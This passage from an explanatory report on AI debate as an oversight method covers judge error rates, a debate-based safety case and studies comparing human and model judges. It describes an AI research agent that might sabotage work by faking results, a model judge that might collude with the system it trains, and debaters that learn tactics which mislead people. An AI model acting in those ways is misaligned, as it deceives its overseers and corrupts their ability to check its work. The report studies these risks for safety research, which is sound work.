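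The idea still seems useful for well-understood biases that stay much the same across subjects. It offers less protection against new ways of misleading people that emerge during training, because nobody has measured them yet.

Developers could also improve the human verdicts before fitting a judge to them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy by 19.5 points, from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who judged alone gained 16.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the debate itself. Letting judges discuss the case is riskier. In panels of similar judges, minority members who started with the right answer gave it up more often than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

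### What a safety case requires of the judge

How much error is acceptable depends on what the developer wants to claim about the trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through one such claim. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

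The argument compares the trained agent with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess each line of debate. This process would take too much computation to run. The developer has to show that debate training gives nearly the same answers as the process, and that the process's answers are mostly true.

For the answers to be mostly true, the judge's systematic errors must be small. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. They ask for separate bounds on how far human judgments systematically depart from the truth and how far the simulated judge systematically departs from human judgments.

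The simulated judge's maximum error rate is the sum of the two bounds. If people are wrong on at most 5% of the questions that reach the judge, and the simulated judge differs from them on at most 3%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 8%. But both bounds must hold for the questions that trained debaters choose to bring to the judge. In the earlier example, the judge differed from people on 3% of ordinary debates and on 49% once the tactic had spread. People accepted wrong answers often enough in the experiments by Wen and colleagues to suggest that the human bound could be even harder to meet.

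Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates for the human bound. In mathematics, researchers could compare human judgments with known answers, although the results might not apply to subjects that lack known answers. In other subjects, they could look for known biases, but they would miss unidentified ones.

They worry most that a capable simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgments, perhaps in collusion with the system it is helping to train. A developer could try to rule this out by testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but that approach may not work for a very capable judge. It also doesn't address ordinary, unintentional prediction errors that debaters learn to exploit.

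Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the systematic error has to be. They rely on the setting to limit the harm from the remaining errors. The agent works in an isolated data centre, developers keep retraining it, and serious sabotage is supposed to require many bad actions. Since nobody knows which errors the judge will miss, they assume each one does the most harm possible. If an agent took 1,000 actions before the next reset and the judge's errors allowed 1% of them to be harmful, the developer would have to show that about ten coordinated bad actions, plus a margin for bad luck, could not cause a disaster. If a single bad action could cause one, the argument fails however closely the judge matches people on average.

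The researchers suggest giving human judges better tools, finding the right number and mix of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to judge systematically wrongly. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure, and they don't think current techniques are enough to make the overall argument strong.

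## Verdicts in training compared with one person judging at deployment

People can also judge debates after training. A safety team might have two copies of a trained system debate whether some code contains a backdoor, then act on one person's verdict. The original proposal doesn't require a debate at this stage, because the trained system can answer directly. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) would keep human-judged debate for questions that need the most reliable answers, such as checks on a system's safety. He expects a small group of highly trained judges to do this work and doesn't expect debate to become a product for ordinary users.

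### How the two tasks differ

| | A verdict during training | One person's verdict at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Shifts the model's weights slightly | Settles one decision |
| Number | 51,200 in the example run | One, or a few from a small panel |
| Time available | Usually seconds, from a model judge | Minutes or hours |
| Questions to the debaters | None in the runs described earlier | Possible |
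| Consulting others | Repeated votes, usually from one model | Colleagues, experts and other sources |
| Withholding a verdict | Gives each side 0.5 | Leaves the question open |
| Debaters' practice against this judge | Throughout the run | Usually none |

The option to withhold a verdict matters most at deployment. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50-50 unless one side has fully made its case, even if one side clearly argued better. He accepts that many debates will then remain unresolved, as long as the resolved ones are right. In training, a judge this strict would teach the debaters little about hard questions, because many of those debates would end at 50-50 and earn the same reward.

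Human judges' confidence helps identify their mistakes. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgments with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, and 65% of the questions remained. The gain was smaller for Michael and colleagues, whose judges were right 84% of the time overall and 88% when they were at least 95% confident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a threshold of 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the judgments.

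Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read the finished debate. But the questions being debated had one right answer for everyone. Michael and colleagues note that when the best answer depends on who is asking, as when planning a holiday, the debaters need to know the person's situation and goals, and may have to ask. Debaters trained with a judge that never replies get no practice at finding out what a person needs. Michael and colleagues also warn that debaters could use the conversation to get the person to accept a misleading framing of the question.

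Consulting other people can help a great deal. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on a question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Discussion may add little to accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 63.0% of people assigned to groups were right after reading the debate, and 62.2% were right after talking it over. Using six judges is practical for one important decision, but a training run would need 307,200 human verdicts.

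### Random errors

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are random. A correct answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, a difference of 0.4. If four of the eight debates on a question have correct answers, those four win more verdicts than the other four on 81% of such questions and fewer on only 6%. Over a whole step of 512 debates, half with correct answers, the difference between the two averages will usually lie between 0.32 and 0.48, so nearly every step pushes the model towards correct answers.

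A person who relies on one such verdict is wrong 30% of the time, and no later verdict corrects the mistake. A judge that is good enough for training can therefore be far too unreliable to decide whether some code is safe to run.

Fitting a model to human verdicts can also remove some random error. Irving and colleagues note that this is the only way supervised learning can go beyond its training data. If labellers are sometimes careless but rarely make the same mistake, a model that learns their usual verdict may be more accurate than any one of them.

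### Systematic errors

During training, each win makes a tactic that wins regardless of the truth more common. A person judging one debate at deployment sees the tactic once and may notice it, but seeing it only once doesn't guarantee that they won't be misled.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how well such tactics work on people. The researchers generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four tactics: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or writing at greater length. Each of 369 people judged a single debate. The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers gave the tactics to both true and false accusations, so this shift came from the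 rhetoric and not from which side was right. Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

For one person judging at deployment, an effect of this size would change about nine verdicts in 100, some of them in favour of the right side. In training, the effect accumulates. If one side used such a tactic in half of the 51,200 debates in the example run, its advantage would be nearly 20 times the standard error, so the algorithm would easily detect it. Once both sides used the tactic, neither would gain from it, but a debater who dropped it would start to lose, so training would probably preserve it.

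Unlike a frozen judge, a person can learn from mistakes. Bowman suspects that careful judges eventually stop falling for a fallacy if someone keeps pointing it out, and he says that people shouldn't rely on debate if some blind spots resist this kind of training. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study practised for months and were told the right answer after every debate. Bowman reports that they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. At deployment, people may never find out whether they were right.

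Adding more judges doesn't remove an error that they share. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If *K* judges each have error rate *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

(1/*K*) *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* = 0, five judges reduce the variance to a fifth. With *ρ* = 0.5, they reduce it only to three-fifths, about the same as 1.7 independent judges would. With *ρ* = 1, extra judges make no difference. The models in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three marked 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. These models were marking answers, not debates, but the result is a reason not to expect as much from a panel of models as Khan and colleagues got from pooling people's verdicts.

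### Whether debaters selected for a model judge help people

Debaters who learn to persuade a model might become clearer and better at finding evidence, which would also help a person. They might instead learn what appeals to models. The main human studies of this question date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-4 and other models that developers have since replaced as debaters.

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, as Anthropic did in 2023, and again only the debaters could read the story. Two debaters argued for different answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech, and a program checked their quotations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech. A second GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to act like a judge and also unable to see the story, selected the most persuasive one. This best-of-16 selection favoured the same kind of speech that training against a model judge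 would, without changing the debaters' weights. In the main human test, 21 people judged sessions on 47 questions and gave 953 verdicts.

Michael and colleagues had used similar questions a year earlier, mostly with human debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters, extend the debate for a small deduction from their score, and state a probability instead of choosing a side. In a smaller set of sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, and its speeches were used without selection.

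| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Without any arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, both people and the model judge were 28 percentage points more accurate with debates whose speeches were chosen to persuade a model than without any arguments. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the selection caused the benefit. In several human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, ranging from no selection to best-of-16, people's accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small effect of selection, but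 a large one seems unlikely.

The clearest effect of debater quality on human judges was that they were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did. Their accuracy was very similar with the two weaker models, although model judges rated those models far apart. On a chess-style rating scale, Claude 2.1 was 139 points above GPT-3.5, which implies that it would win 69% of their debates, and only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

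The benefit of selecting speeches with one judge may not carry over fully even to another model. GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, had selected the speeches. Part of the benefit may therefore depend on selecting for the same judge. But GPT-4-Base also strongly preferred whichever answer appeared in one position, so it may have been bad at choosing speeches.

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy reflects the judge more than consultancy itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team that later trained debaters with self-play says that the judge believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so a judge that believed them that often could be right at most 60% of the time. Human judges' 78% is a fairer figure to compare with debate.

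The GPT-4 debates in Michael and colleagues' study show that an opponent isn't enough if neither side argues well. About a third of the material those debaters quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. GPT-4 was also a poor liar, and human judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Consultancy therefore looked better with GPT-4 than with skilled human liars, who deceived the judge 40% of the time.

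More recent studies have tested debate on people who already hold a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised accuracy by 10% over consultancy, with a gain of 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 507 people and much newer debaters. Debate raised accuracy by about 16 points, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

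Those participants each judged one debate on an unfamiliar subject, without weeks of training or a story against which quotations could be verified. An ordinary user would probably resemble them more than Khan and colleagues' selected annotators. The newer debaters also hadn't been trained or selected against a model judge, so their results don't show whether doing so would help people or mislead them.

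### What these results say about training rewards

When each debate has one right answer and one wrong one, a judge with accuracy *c* gives the right side an average reward of *c* and the wrong side 1 − *c*. The difference, 2*c* − 1, is 0.52 for Khan and colleagues' model judge and 0.76 for their human judges.

In the 2026 human study, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A person who is still wrong more than two times in five is poor support for an important decision. When the verdicts are used as a reward, the same conversion takes the difference from −0.17 to +0.15. Verdicts given before the debate would therefore have trained a model towards the wrong answers, while verdicts given afterwards would on average train it towards the right ones. The signal would be weak, so a developer would need roughly 40 times as many debates as with an answer key.

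That average also hides differences between questions. About half of the participants started with a false belief, so their errors were not random. If almost everyone starts with the same false belief about a topic, verdicts could still favour the wrong answer after the debate, and training on that topic would then make the model worse.

In all these studies, the researchers assigned the debaters their answers, which made accuracy easy to measure. During training, a proposer usually chooses its own answer, and a judge that can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one may not be able to rank eight similar attempts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is closer to training because the debater chooses its answer and the researchers treat the verdict as a reward label.

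The debaters' earlier training may also make debate look safer than it is. Developers had trained these models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers tried to reduce these concessions by choosing more plausible wrong answers and changing the prompts. Training debaters to win would penalise any remaining concessions, so debaters assigned the wrong answer could improve more than those assigned the right one.

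Experiments without training can therefore show whether a judge's rewards would initially push debaters in the right direction, but not whether they would keep doing so after thousands of updates. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, and accuracy rose by four points, but they measured it with model judges, so their result doesn't show whether people would also have judged better.

### Whose judgment a learned judge represents

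A judge model fitted to many people's verdicts reflects a mixture of their views rather than any one person's, and debaters trained on it learn to appeal to that mixture.

The mixture depends on whom the researchers recruited. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts collected by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Michael and colleagues' judges were largely undergraduate debaters. Khan and colleagues selected their annotators partly for how often they agreed with one another. This method avoided using the right answers to choose annotators, but it also tends to exclude people with unusual views, whether they are mistaken or have noticed something the others missed.

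For factual questions, averaging many people's verdicts can help by cancelling out individual quirks. It works less well when the right answer depends on the person. A judge trained on travellers who mostly prefer warm places would reward debaters for recommending Bali, even to someone who has asked for snow. An average can also hide how much debate helps a particular person. On controversial claims, the average gain over consultancy was 10%, but sceptical judges gained less than half as much.

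A named person who judges at deployment can explain a verdict, answer objections and take responsibility for the result. When a learned judge scores debates in training, no labeller has decided those debates, so responsibility falls on the developers who chose the labellers, trained the judge and decided to rely on it. They can publish its error rates, but these don't show why the judge ruled as it did in a particular debate. A model judge's written explanation may not help either, since it may not describe what determined the verdict.

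### Facing debaters who trained on another judge

Some of what debaters learn from a model judge would probably also persuade a person, and for good reasons. For example, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote more of the story, which gives any judge more evidence.

Other habits learned in training would probably fail with a human judge. The single player in Google DeepMind's experiment won by praising its own solution in the voice of the critic or the judge, which a human reader would find strange. This could still do harm by taking up space the debater could have used for an argument.

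The greater danger is a weakness that people and models share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* provides some evidence of this. The study used six language models to screen the rewritten debates, and kept a debate only if the tactic moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved no model's verdict the other way. The tactics that passed also worked on people. The study didn't show people the rejected versions, so we can't tell whether the screening made the tactics more persuasive to them.

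The experiments by Wen and colleagues are a stronger warning. They trained one of their models on a predictor fitted to Khan and colleagues' human judgments. A different group of people then made more mistakes when judging that model's answers. Unlike a debater, the model had no opponent to expose its false claims.

The reports on the debate training runs described earlier include no human verdicts on the trained debaters. A direct test would be to show people debates from before and after a training run, on questions with known answers, without saying which were which. If the frozen judge's accuracy held steady but people's fell, the debaters would have learned something that misleads people more than it misleads the model. Some of the people in the test should resemble the eventual users, because highly trained judges might resist tactics that work on everyone else.

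Debaters can't learn from the mistakes of a person judging at deployment unless developers train on that person's verdicts. If developers use deployment verdicts as rewards, or train the next judge on them, the debaters will adapt to these people as well. A mistake that affected one decision could then influence many later ones.
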